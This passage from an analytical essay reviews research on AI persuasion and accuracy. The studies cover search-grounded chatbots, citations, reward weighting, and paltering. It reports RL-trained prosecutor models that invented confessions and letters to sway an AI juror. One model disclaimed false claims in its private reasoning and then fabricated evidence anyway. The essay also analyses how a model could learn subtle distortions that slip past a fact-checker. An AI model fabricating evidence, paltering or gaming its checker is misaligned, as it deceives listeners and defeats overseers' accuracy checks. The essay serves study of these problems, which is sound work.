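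If models make false claims because they run out of true ones in memory, search should help a lot, since the web contains far more about bus fares than any model can reliably recall. The 20th claim could then be almost as accurate as the first. But search can't find evidence that doesn't exist, and a model with search can still make things up.

Search also has fewer errors to correct when a model is already accurate. The main text of *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* mentions no search tool, yet only 2.1% of GPT-5.6 Terra's claims scored below 50 for accuracy. Search might still have helped on particular issues. The share of accurate claims ranged from 83.5% to 99.3% across the 60 issues and was below 90% on five of them.

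### Replacing false claims with true ones

No published experiment appears to have randomized whether a persuasive model could use search in each conversation and then measured both opinion change and the accuracy of the model's claims.

The closest experiment is in *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024). It tested a system called PersuaBot, built on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which are now old models. PersuaBot first has the model write a reply from memory. It then splits the reply into sections, labels each with its purpose and checks the claims against a collection of documents. When a section fails the check, PersuaBot searches for true information that would serve the same purpose.

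In the PersuaBot paper's example, a model raising money for Save the Children invented a girl named Maria whom the charity had helped out of poverty. Because a search for Maria might have found nothing useful, PersuaBot searched instead for inspiring stories of children the charity had saved, and found one about two sisters injured by a landmine in Yemen. If a search finds nothing suitable, PersuaBot drops that part of the argument. The model then rewrites the whole reply around the facts that remain.

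Furumai and colleagues compared PersuaBot with the same language model without retrieval, and with an earlier retrieval chatbot designed to answer questions accurately. That chatbot removes unsupported claims but doesn't look for persuasive replacements. Each system tried to persuade simulated users, half of them receptive and half resistant, to donate to the charity, visit Japan or look after their health. Crowd workers rated the conversations for persuasiveness from 1 to 5 and judged whether the documents supported each claim. These are averages over the three tasks and two kinds of user:

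| System | Claims supported (GPT-3.5) | Persuasiveness (GPT-3.5) | Claims supported (Llama 3) | Persuasiveness (Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 79% | 3.9 | 84% | 3.9 |
| Question-answering chatbot | 90% | 3.6 | 85% | 2.9 |
| PersuaBot | 96% | 3.9 | 94% | 3.9 |

The question-answering chatbot lost some persuasiveness with GPT-3.5. With Llama 3, it lost a full point and hardly improved the share of supported claims. PersuaBot made more supported claims than the ungrounded models, and raters found it just as persuasive. Much of the persuasiveness lost through grounding may therefore come from deleting claims without replacing them.

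Furumai and colleagues also had real people talk to the charity chatbots, with 40 people for each system. All the systems used GPT-3.5. PersuaBot scored 3.9 for persuasiveness, with 94.3% of its claims supported. GPT-3.5 without retrieval scored 3.5, with 76.1% supported, and the question-answering chatbot scored 3.1, with 88.8% supported. If the published spreads are standard deviations, the interval for PersuaBot's lead over GPT-3.5 without retrieval is about 0.0 to 0.8, so PersuaBot may not have been more persuasive, but it probably wasn't less persuasive.

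However, these ratings measure how persuasive the chatbots seemed, not changes in opinion or actual donations. The criterion was whether a reply "should aim to change the user's thoughts or beliefs", so a chatbot could score well just by trying hard to persuade. The experiment suggests that a persuader can stay close to its documents without seeming less persuasive, but because PersuaBot adds several steps besides retrieval, it doesn't show how much of that is due to search.

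### Informing people and persuading them

Factuality tests usually measure how accurate a model is when it informs people, which may be a poor guide to how accurate it is when it persuades them. The question-answering chatbot was 98% accurate in an earlier test of answering questions. But when it used Llama 3 to persuade resistant users to visit Japan, the documents supported only 66.8% of its claims, compared with 80.5% for Llama 3 without retrieval.

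The two tests used different tasks and documents, so we can't attribute the whole gap to persuasion. But Furumai and colleagues found a plausible cause in the replies. When the retrieved facts weren't enough to make a persuasive case, the chatbot added unsupported claims. A chatbot needs only a date to tell someone when a temple was built, but to sell a holiday to a person who hates travelling, it needs facts that may not be in the documents.

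A low error rate with search, whether measured by the developer or independently, is therefore weak evidence about a persuasive model's accuracy. It shows that the model can use sources accurately when the task requires only an accurate answer.

### How grounding can fail

A persuasive model may search only for evidence that supports its case. For example, PersuaBot searched for inspiring stories about rescued children, a query that was unlikely to return evidence that a programme had failed. The reply could be misleading even if every claim in it were true.

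The sources may also be partisan. When one real user worried that the charity might misuse donations, PersuaBot replied that 85% of the charity's spending in 2021 had gone to programme services. The figure may well be right, but PersuaBot took its facts from the charity's own website, and the raters checked claims against the same website. Their check measures faithfulness, meaning whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. An unfaithful claim can still be true if the evidence for it is elsewhere.

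Even with a good source, the model can overstate the evidence in it. A model could turn that 85% into "85 cents of every dollar reaches a child", although programme spending can include salaries and transport. A reader who followed the citation would find a real page with the right number on it. Even people can easily miss small changes. In Furumai and colleagues' diagram, the charity works in over 100 countries, but their description of the same reply refers to "more than 100 years of its activities".

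Sometimes a citation has nothing to do with how the model arrived at its claim. In an experiment on trust, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*) had ChatGPT answer a question, then ran the answer through a search engine and attached the top results as "valid" citations. ChatGPT hadn't read those pages. A page that resembles a claim may support it, contradict it or just mention the same subject. To find out how often citations fail, someone has to compare each sentence with its cited page and separately check whether the page is reliable.

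A reply can also mix supported and unsupported claims, as the question-answering chatbot's replies did, and readers may assume that the citations support every claim. The next section covers models that fabricate claims even when researchers give them a complete set of evidence.

### The cost in time and claims

Searching takes time, and a model that needs a source for every claim may make fewer claims. The AI was 4.2 points less persuasive when its speed and message length were matched to the elite debaters', but a search that took a few seconds, instead of the 92 imposed there, would probably reduce its persuasiveness much less.

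If requiring sources removed a third of a model's claims, the model would lose about 1.5 points, based on the earlier estimate of 2.6 points per doubling of the number of claims. But Costello and colleagues detected no loss from cutting about a third of the claims.

Better accuracy might not make up for the loss. Across the human and AI conditions in the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 against 0.75). The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. So a campaign that cares only about persuasion would have little reason to pay for search unless it produced more claims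 or better ones.

A persuasive model given search might well make more claims, so listeners could hear more false ones even if its accuracy improved. If a model makes 10 claims to each listener and 78% are accurate, each listener hears an average of 2.2 false claims. If search let it make 30 claims at 90% accuracy, each listener would hear an average of 3.

### Do visible citations persuade?

A developer can use search without showing the sources, so the effect of citations on the listener is separate from the effect of search. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 303 people each asked ten questions and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations. Some citations were random links taken from other people's questions.

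People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. Even random links raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People checked a citation in only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and they gave those answers lower trust ratings. Perhaps they checked because they were already suspicious.

The effect was small, with the number of citations explaining about 0.7% of the variation in ratings, as calculated from the published test statistic. The test also treats roughly 3,000 ratings as independent, although they came from 303 people, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

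*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) came closer to measuring persuasion. In the study, 394 Americans researched a controversial topic, such as universal health care, with a chatbot that searched the web, and then wrote a short essay. The chatbot used sources in every condition, but the interface either hid them or displayed them in one of four ways. The chatbot was informing people and had no side to argue for.

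Only one display, a sidebar that lined up each source with its place in the text, was associated with a larger change in agreement (coefficient 1.89, p < .05). This is weak evidence that citations persuade. He and Liu's model lets the sidebar's effect vary with the number of citations, so the 1.89 appears to describe a conversation with no citations. Each citation lowers the estimate by 0.06, which would leave 0.45 after 24 citations, though that decline was not statistically significant. The analysis also adjusts for how often people hovered over and clicked on sources. The display affects both hovering and clicking, so the adjustment may remove part of the display's effect or distort it.

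Naming sources in the text may matter more than links. In Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, each standard deviation increase in the AI's use of sources and expert opinion was associated with 3.24 points more belief reduction (interval 1.39 to 5.20), after adjusting for its other tactics. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how often the AI cited sources, and it could probably cite more where the evidence against a theory was stronger.

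In the same research, people who scored one point higher on a seven-point scale of general trust in AI changed their beliefs by about 2.1 points more. If trust works the same way here and citations raise it only slightly, the added trust should make a model only slightly more persuasive.

### Separating accuracy from the number of claims

A model with search might be more accurate only because it makes fewer claims. Even without search, GPT-4o was 78% accurate when its prompt led it to make about 10 claims.

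A good test would use one model and one prompt, randomly assign access to search, and let the number of claims vary in half the conversations while holding it at about 12 in the rest. The results might look like this, where only the first row comes from a real experiment:

| Condition | Claims | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|
| No search, free to make any number | 25 | 62% |
| Search, free to make any number | 15 | 80% |
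| No search, about 12 claims | 12 | 75% |
| Search, about 12 claims | 12 | 82% |

In this example, search raises accuracy by 18 points when the number of claims can change but by only 7 when it is fixed, so most of the improvement would come from making fewer claims. Measuring opinion change in the same conditions would show whether search makes a model less persuasive and, if so, whether that is because the model makes fewer claims.

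To keep the average near 12, the researchers could use the formula with which Hackenburg and colleagues reset the AI's length target each day:

target = (desired average − p × average so far) / (1 − p),

where p is the share of the data they have already collected. If a model has averaged 14 claims halfway through and the goal is 12, the target for the second half is 10.

All four groups should wait equally long for replies and see no citations. A fifth group could get the same replies as the second group, but with the citations visible, to measure the effect of showing them. Measuring persuasion would again take about 1,500 people per group, but a few dozen conversations would probably be enough to detect an 18-point difference in accuracy.

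The fact-checkers would have to look beyond the pages the persuader found. The UK researchers' automated checker also searches the web, so if it relied on the same mistaken page as the persuader, it would score a false claim as accurate.

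## Training on persuasion and accuracy together

Developers can use prompts and search after a model is trained. During training, they can change the reward instead. Outcome-only training doesn't reward accuracy, so the obvious fix is to add a reward for it.

### Putting accuracy in the reward

The simplest formula is

reward = persuasion + λ × accuracy

The weight λ (lambda) is how many points of persuasive effect the developer would give up for one more point of accuracy. At λ = 0.1, the developer would give up one point of persuasive effect for ten more points of accuracy.

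A developer could instead subtract a penalty for each false claim, but a model can exploit either method. If accuracy is scored as a percentage, a model can raise the score of a reply with two false claims out of ten from 80% to 90% by adding ten trivial truths, though the listener still hears both falsehoods. A penalty per false claim removes the incentive to add trivial truths, but the model can then avoid the penalty most easily by saying very little that anyone could check.

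To see what the weight does, imagine that training could produce three models:

| Model | Persuasive effect | Claim accuracy | Reward at λ = 0.01 | Reward at λ = 0.2 | Reward at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 70 | **9.7** | 23.0 | 65.0 |
| B | 8.5 | 88 | 9.4 | **26.1** | 78.9 |
| C | 6 | 92 | 6.9 | 24.4 | **79.6** |

B scores highest for any λ between about 0.03 and 0.63. It scores higher than A once 18 points of accuracy are worth more than half a point of persuasion, and lower than C only when four points of accuracy are worth more than 2.5 points of persuasion. Because this range is wide, the developer can set λ imprecisely and still get B, the sensible model.

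If we replace B with a model D that has an effect of 7 points and 78% accuracy, no weight gives D the highest score, because D beats A only when λ is above 0.25 and beats C only when λ is below 0.07. D is still on the Pareto frontier, since neither A nor C is better on both counts. On a graph of persuasion against accuracy, a straight line from A to C passes through 7.9 points at 78% accuracy, so D lies below the line, while B lies well above it. A point below such a line can never have the highest weighted sum, because one end of the line always scores higher.

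Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants. A developer who cares only about averages could give 64% of listeners model A and the rest model C, which would average 78% accuracy and 7.9 points of persuasion. That beats model D, but most listeners would be talking to model A, which is only 70% accurate.

A fixed accuracy floor avoids the problem. If the rule is to find the most persuasive model with at least 75% accuracy, A is out and D beats C. To train towards the floor, the developer can penalise only the shortfall:

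reward = persuasion − μ × max(0, 75 − accuracy)

A is five points below the floor, so D has the highest reward for any μ above 0.4. The drawback is that accuracy above the floor earns no extra reward, so training does not push a model from 76% to 90%, even if the change would barely reduce its persuasiveness.

The mathematics doesn't determine λ, and commercial incentives may push developers to set it near zero. El and Zou point out that the harm from deceptive marketing and disinformation usually falls on the public, while the company responsible pays only if a court finds it liable. Training without regard to accuracy also doesn't require expensive hardware. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that the reward modelling in the UK experiments let a model on modest hardware match the persuasiveness of a system like GPT-4.

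### Prosecutors at the Old Bailey

Wei and colleagues ran the most detailed test of such rewards so far. They used records of 1,221 criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The model being trained, called the sender, plays the prosecutor and has three rounds to persuade a juror to convict. Another language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays the juror and outputs a probability of guilt after each round.

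Every case comes with a fixed list of evidence. If the prosecutor mentions a witness, document or date that isn't on the list, the prosecutor made it up, so checking doesn't require a web search. This measures faithfulness to the case file, which is a little different from truth, but it is much less ambiguous than scoring claims about politics.

Wei and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 of the cases and tested them on the other 100. A neutral juror started with a 50% belief in guilt. A stubborn one started at 10% and had instructions to demand overwhelming proof. These are the results of outcome-only training with the stubborn juror:

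| Measure | Before training | After 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift, 4B model | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Belief shift, 8B model | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Fabricated claims per game | about 1 | more than 6 |

The juror started at 0.10, so a shift of 0.86 left it 96% sure of guilt on average. By then, nearly every game contained false information, compared with 73% after training against the neutral juror. Fabrication was apparently more useful against a juror that was harder to persuade. Both models also fabricated more in two settings they hadn't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

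Some of the inventions were absurd. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, tried no later than 1913, the trained 4B model made up a handwritten confession and footage from a pub's surveillance camera.

The prompt for these runs already instructed the model to be honest about what it presented, but the instruction evidently had little effect once training had rewarded the model for ignoring it.

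Wei and colleagues recorded which of 42 persuasion strategies appeared in each of 8,800 of these conversations. After adjusting for the prompt, the sender and the strength of the case, they found the correlations mentioned earlier, in which misrepresentation, false information and logical appeal went with larger belief shifts. They classed 11 strategies as misaligned because these distort the facts or coerce the listener. One of the 11, "belief coercion" (telling the juror what probability to hold), also had one of the largest correlations.

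The misaligned tactics that correlated most strongly with persuasiveness were also the ones that training amplified most, which is some evidence that training selected for them and that their increase was not just drift. But the correlations may partly reflect other features of the speeches, since a model that invents a confession may also write a more confident speech around it.

### Whether the models recognised their own inventions

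Wei and colleagues then tested whether the models could identify their own fabrications. They took 100 fabricated claims from each model at steps 0, 50 and 100 of training and asked the model, at each step, whether each claim about the case was true. In one version, the model saw only the case file and the claim. In the other, they returned the model to the middle of its speech to the juror, and the judge interrupted to ask for a truthful answer.

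Claims invented later in training, such as a Victorian surveillance video, were easier to recognise as false. But when judging the same set of claims, models further into training accepted more fabrications as true. Models also made more mistakes in the middle of a speech than outside one. Wei and colleagues conclude that fabrication came partly from deception and partly from hallucination, where the model doesn't recognise that it has no support for the claim.

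Every claim in these tests was false, so a model that had become more inclined to answer "true" to everything would look worse at recognising fabrications even if it could tell true from false as well as before. Training that rewards certainty about the defendant's guilt could well create that inclination. Including an equal number of real evidence items would have distinguished it from a loss of the ability to tell true from false.

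To teach the models to spot fabrications, Wei and colleagues added a second training task in which the models judged whether evidence was real. This time the examples were balanced across invented claims, real evidence, real evidence with one detail changed, and real evidence in different words. The models became almost perfect at recognising fabrications but still used about as many misaligned strategies as before, which suggests that a lack of knowledge was not the main problem.

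So recognising a false claim and leaving it out are separate skills, at least when including it still earns a higher reward. The earlier discussion of accuracy instructions assumed that a model that could identify its doubtful claims would drop them when told to. GPT-4o did roughly that in the conspiracy experiments, but it had not just been trained to persuade regardless of accuracy.

### Remedies that wore off

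Wei and colleagues also tried giving the models better habits before the persuasion training began. One remedy was a long prompt that defined all 42 strategies and prohibited the 11 misaligned ones. They could also fine-tune the sender on 614 conversations free of misaligned strategies, written either by the sender itself or by OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.4-mini. Before any reinforcement learning, these changes reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game:

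| Preparation | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Long prompt | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Long prompt and its own clean examples | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Long prompt and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | −45.1% | −16.4% |

Outcome-only training then undid most of the improvement. The models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others but also drifted back towards the prohibited tactics.

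In one unusually clear example of this failure, a 4B model listed false claims and misrepresentation in its private reasoning as tactics to avoid, then presented the juror with an invented letter dated 1 November 1849. It described that date as "just one week before" the assault, which took place two days later, on 3 November.

An instruction to be truthful may work on an ordinary commercial model but fail on one that has been through outcome-only training. Training a model for persuasion first and adding the instruction afterwards may therefore not be enough to keep it accurate.

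### What the penalties achieved

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues kept the long prompt and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned strategy that appeared in a game. A prohibited strategy was then worth using only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. They trained these models for 200 steps, twice as many as the outcome-only models.

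They report that misaligned strategies fell by 55% to 72% while belief shift improved by 26% to 49%. They don't spell out the baseline for these percentages, but the gains in belief shift read most naturally as improvements on the model before reinforcement learning. On that assumption, we can work out roughly where each model ended up and how much of the unconstrained gain it achieved:

| Model and preparation | Misaligned strategies | Reported gain in belief shift | Implied belief shift | Share of the unconstrained gain |
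|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, long prompt only | −56.7% | +27.3% | 0.62 | 36% |
| 8B, long prompt only | −55.3% | +26.0% | 0.47 | 20% |
| 4B, GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −72.1% | +31.0% | 0.64 | 41% |
| 8B, GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −60.5% | +48.5% | 0.55 | 37% |

The last two columns are approximate. Every row uses the untrained models' values, 0.49 and 0.37, as the starting point, but the long prompt or the clean examples may have changed that starting point.

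Whether this counts as a success depends on which model the penalised models are compared with. Compared with the model they started from, they became more persuasive and less prone to misaligned strategies, so there was no tradeoff. That probably holds even if the reductions in misaligned strategies are relative to the outcome-only models, which used at least 25% more kinds of misaligned strategy than the untrained ones. If the increase was 25%, a 55% reduction from that level would still leave 44% fewer kinds than at the start.

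The penalised models were much less persuasive than the model trained only on outcomes, reaching shifts of between 0.47 and 0.64 compared with 0.86. A company that trained with penalties would be at a real disadvantage with this juror if its rival trained without them.

Some of that loss came from poor searching, though. Under the same penalty, the 8B model was more persuasive and used fewer misaligned strategies with GPT-5.4-mini's examples than without them. The version without examples therefore wasn't on the frontier, because 200 steps of training had missed better honest arguments. Nobody knows how much more a stronger teacher or a longer search would have improved these results. With the examples, both small models reached combinations of persuasiveness and misaligned strategy use comparable to those of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The general pattern was the same with a larger sender,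 Qwen3-14B, and with a different juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

In the sailor's case, a 4B model trained with penalties dropped the confession and the video. It relied on the clothes found under the bed, the defendants' denials and the remark one of them made on arrest, and still raised the juror's belief from 0.10 to 0.82 in two rounds. This is a single example that Wei and colleagues picked out, but it shows that real evidence could move the juror a long way.

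### Why distortion was harder to remove than coercion

Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics. The models largely stopped ordering the juror to reach a verdict, but they were slower to stop misstating and inventing evidence, which are the tactics that matter for accuracy.

One likely reason is that coercion is visible in the wording. A model can avoid writing "you must convict" without checking the evidence, but it has to compare each sentence with the evidence to avoid misrepresenting it. The penalties didn't make the models noticeably better at that comparison.

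The form of the penalty may be another reason. A game lost 0.3 for false information whether it contained one fabricated claim or six, so a model that had invented a witness could also invent a document and a bank record without further penalty. Outcome-only training had increased the number of kinds of misaligned strategy by just over a quarter but had multiplied the number of fabrications several times, so a yes-or-no penalty misses most of what went wrong.

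The training algorithm, GRPO, makes this worse. It generates several attempts at the same case and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt contains at least one fabrication, they all lose the same 0.3, and the penalty doesn't affect which ones are reinforced. With a penalty for each fabricated claim, an attempt with two fabrications would still lose less reward than one with six. Combining that penalty with the detection training might work better than either alone, since the model could recognise its fabrications and would also lose reward for them.

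### Rewarding accurate beliefs

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures deception by its effect on the listener's beliefs. In the main training task, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house. The seller knows which of five features, such as a garage or a quiet location, the house really has. A language model estimates what the buyer believes about each feature before and after the conversation. The measure, belief misalignment, is how much further from the truth the buyer's beliefs are after the conversation than before, divided by the number of messages from the seller.

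A reward based on belief misalignment wouldn't need a list of false claims, and it would also penalize true statements that left the buyer with the wrong idea. Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deceptiveness, and their ratings correlated more closely with belief misalignment (0.79) than with the number of false statements (0.61).

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Their results include these, where KTO, REINFORCE and PPO are training algorithms:

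| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned Llama | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, for task reward and low deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE, for low deception | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, for low deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced belief misalignment by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned model. Abdulhai and colleagues say this came "without significant sacrifice to task performance", but the task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. This drop is unlikely to be noise, because with the published spreads it would be nearly four standard errors even with only 100 conversations per model.

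Training for honesty also doesn't explain the whole loss, since KTO training for task reward alone ended at 0.40 too, below the untrained model's 0.52. KTO training seems to have hurt the seller's performance whatever its goal, so the table doesn't show how persuasive a well-trained honest seller would be.

Fine-tuning on filtered conversations gave the more encouraging result. Compared with the instruction-tuned model, it halved belief misalignment and lowered task reward by 0.01. As with GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples, imitation improved the model with little loss of reward. But the study did not follow it with outcome-only training, and the Old Bailey results suggest that the improvement might not have lasted if it had.

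The REINFORCE model is a real counterpart to model D. No other model in the table beats it on both measures, but for any weight on misalignment, either the filtered model or PPO scores higher. Its lead over PPO in task reward is only 0.01, so the resemblance may be due to rounding or sampling.

Instructions to be truthful were unreliable in this setting too. Among the larger models, misalignment fell from 0.48 to 0.33 with the instruction for Google's Gemma, but rose from 0.67 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

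### Learning to satisfy the checker

If the reward includes accuracy, something has to score it, and the model can learn to raise that score without becoming more accurate. This is another case of Goodhart's law.

Suppose each false claim adds 0.3 points of persuasion and the penalty is 0.5 points for each one the checker finds. The checker finds 95% of crude inventions but only 20% of subtle distortions. A crude invention then loses 0.175 points on average (0.3 − 0.95 × 0.5), while a subtle distortion still gains 0.2. Training would remove the inventions and might well increase the distortions:

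| False claims per conversation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Crude inventions | 8 | 0 |
| Subtle distortions | 2 | 6 |
| Found by the checker | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| Actual total | 10 | 6 |

False claims have fallen by 40%, although the checker measured a fall of 85%. The remaining false claims are the ones people are least likely to notice.

A penalty above 1.5 points would make the subtle distortions lower the model's score on average too (0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5). But checkers also flag true claims by mistake, probably most often when the claims are surprising. If the checker wrongly flags a quarter of surprising truths, a 1.5-point penalty takes away an average of 0.375 points for each one, more than the 0.3 it adds, so the model would drop some of its best honest material.

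*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) shows that rewording a claim can change an automated fact-checker's verdict. A small language model rewrote claims using 23 persuasion techniques, making them less than 1.5 tokens longer on average. For the 15 techniques the researchers kept, the rewriting changed whether a claim was true in under 1.5% of cases. A model trained against a checker wouldn't need to be taught these techniques, since any phrasing that happened to pass would earn more reward.

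In the Old Bailey check, the judge model counted a claim as fabricated only if it introduced a specific new fact, such as a named person, an object or a date. It didn't count unjustified inferences or statements that something was missing, and it was told to leave out doubtful cases. These rules are reasonable for avoiding false alarms, but a prosecutor model trained on this check might stop inventing witnesses and instead argue that no innocent man would have behaved this way, which the check wouldn't count as fabrication.

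Wei and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators on 30 conversations. The annotators agreed with the judge on 95% of the verdicts about misaligned strategies, or 91% for the six most common strategies. This is reassuring, but the annotators were reviewing verdicts the judge had already given, which probably raised agreement. Half the conversations came from models with 100 steps of penalty training, but none came from the outcome-only models or from the 200-step models, which showed the largest reductions. The same judge also supplied the penalty and measured the improvement, so any blind spot would affect both.

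The standard precaution is to test the final model's accuracy with a checker that wasn't used in training, preferably along with some human fact-checkers. It also helps to change the training checker from time to time, so that the model doesn't learn to make the errors that one checker misses.

### Listeners that are language models

The listeners in both sets of training experiments were also language models, which probably affected the results more than anything else. The Old Bailey juror was told that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that whatever it revealed was always true. The juror heard no defence lawyer and couldn't see the case file, so it was very vulnerable to fabrication. The 0.86 achieved by the unconstrained models therefore partly reflects the juror's trust, and lying might give a much smaller advantage with real people.

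The theory behind these courtroom games leads to the same conclusion. Its central condition, as Cheng and You describe it, is that a rational listener's beliefs must average out to where they started. If 10% of defendants are guilty and the juror understands how the prosecutor chooses evidence, the juror's belief after hearing the evidence should average 10% over many cases. The stubborn juror's belief averaged 96%. Part of the gap may be legitimate, because the 10% was an instruction rather than an estimate of how many defendants were guilty. But there were more than six fabrications per game, so much of the gap was probably due to gullibility.

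Language models seem easy to talk out of correct answers. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o answered 55.9% of difficult multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 27.3% after three rounds of misleading persuasion, having abandoned 51% of its correct answers. Persuasion towards the right answer was more effective, correcting 85% of its mistakes. A simulated listener therefore favours the truth to some extent, but a persuader that can win half the time with falsehoods still has plenty to gain from them. Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), whom Wei and colleagues cite for work separating rational persuasion from manipulation, raise the same concern in their title, *Learning to persuade exposes how easily LLMs abandon correct beliefs*.

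As a check against human judgement, Cheng and You had 45 participants read 149 simulated conversations. The participants' ratings indicated that the listener's beliefs moved in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. This is useful evidence, but the participants were judging someone else's reactions, which isn't the same as being persuaded themselves. Cheng and You also cite earlier work in which a language model's persuasiveness scores matched human judgements poorly.

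Transfer between simulated listeners is even weaker evidence. The prosecutors did well against a second juror model, and *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that a newer method also worked on listeners it hadn't trained on. It probes the simulated listener's beliefs during the conversation and uses the answers as rewards, which gives the persuader much more frequent feedback than a single score at the end. Success against several models rules out a trick that works on only one of them, but the persuader may still be exploiting a weakness that the models share and people don't have.

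A test on people would need three versions of the same model: one without persuasion training, one trained on belief change alone, and one trained on both belief change and accuracy. The test should compare the third version with both others, since it could easily be more persuasive than the first but less persuasive than the second. As in the experiments proposed earlier, this would take about 1,500 people per version. Some participants should give their opinions again a few days later. If the second version's lead over the third had shrunk by then, a reward based on those later opinions could use a smaller λ.

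## True claims that mislead

A model could score 100 for accuracy on every claim and still leave a listener believing something false. So prompts, search and rewards that restore the accuracy of claims don't necessarily make a model truthful.

### Four true claims about free buses

Suppose five cities have abolished bus fares, and a model is trying to persuade people in a sixth to do the same. It sends this invented message:

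"When Norwick abolished bus fares, ridership rose by 40%. Car traffic in the centre then fell by 15%. Here, free buses would add only £2 million to this year's budget. That is a fraction of what we've spent on roads since 2015."

Every sentence is true, but each one leaves something out:

| Technique | What the message leaves out | What a reader would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Ridership rose by 0%, 2%, 3% and 5% in the other four cities | Free buses usually attract far more riders |
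| Implied cause | Norwick closed two main streets to cars in the same month | Free buses reduced the traffic |
| Missing context | This year's budget would cover only two months, and a full year would cost £12 million | Free buses are cheap |
| Misleading comparison | Roads cost £10 million a year, less than a full year of free buses | The city spends far more on roads than free buses would cost |

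Ridership rose by an average of 10% across the five cities. A fact-checker scoring the four claims separately would have no reason to mark any of them down.

Costello and colleagues describe this as a gap between the "local" truth of each claim and the "global" truth of the conclusion. In their first three studies, they took the conversations in which the model argued for a conspiracy theory and looked at the quarter with the most accurate claims. Belief still rose, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. The researchers didn't randomly assign accuracy, so these conversations may have concerned theories with more true evidence behind them. But the model didn't need many false claims to raise belief.

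### Paltering

Paltering means using true statements to give someone a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying by commission, which requires a false statement, and from lying by omission, where the speaker just fails to correct a mistake. In one example, a company's sales have grown for ten years but its manager expects no growth next year. If a buyer asks about next year, answering "I expect sales to grow" would be a lie by commission, while answering "Our sales have grown consistently for ten years" would be paltering. Staying silent when the buyer assumes that sales will grow would be a lie by omission.

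In their face-to-face experiment, 80 students each tried to sell a piece of land to a buyer who was secretly working with the researchers. The buyer planned a commercial development, which would make the land much more valuable. When the student asked about the plans, the buyer told the truth, lied or paltered, for example by saying "We have only ever developed residential property before."

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial use | Lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after sellers learned the truth (1 to 7) |
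|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter misled sellers almost as often as the lie did and lowered their price 85% as much. The $1.2 million difference was not statistically significant, but its interval runs from about −$1.3 million to $3.7 million, so lying may still have lowered the price more. Sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the truth. They then became much less willing to negotiate again with buyers who had lied or paltered, and the drop was about the same for both.

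Another experiment paired real buyers and sellers online. Buyers told to palter made $1.6 million more per completed deal than buyers told to be honest. But 15% of their negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 2% for the honest group, which cancelled out the gain. Of the 51 buyers told to answer directly and without lying, 10 paltered anyway and 4 lied.

People also seem to mind paltering less than lying. In a hypothetical car sale, 71% of participants chose a palter over the truth, but only 55% of another group chose a lie over the truth. The lie gave an 80% chance of a sale and the palter only 60%, so people gave up expected profit to avoid an outright lie. Training that rewards a model only for changing beliefs would not favor a palter over a more persuasive lie, but adding a penalty for false claims could.

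Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives, of whom 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations and 21% said they lied by commission that often. The survey deserves less weight than the experiments because one co-author, Francesca Gino, has been accused of fabricating data in other papers, which she denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the paper's data, three of her four co-authors say she was involved in collecting data for the survey but not for the other studies, and the fourth doesn't know.

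### The prosecutor who tells the truth

True statements can persuade even a perfectly rational listener. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full result honestly.

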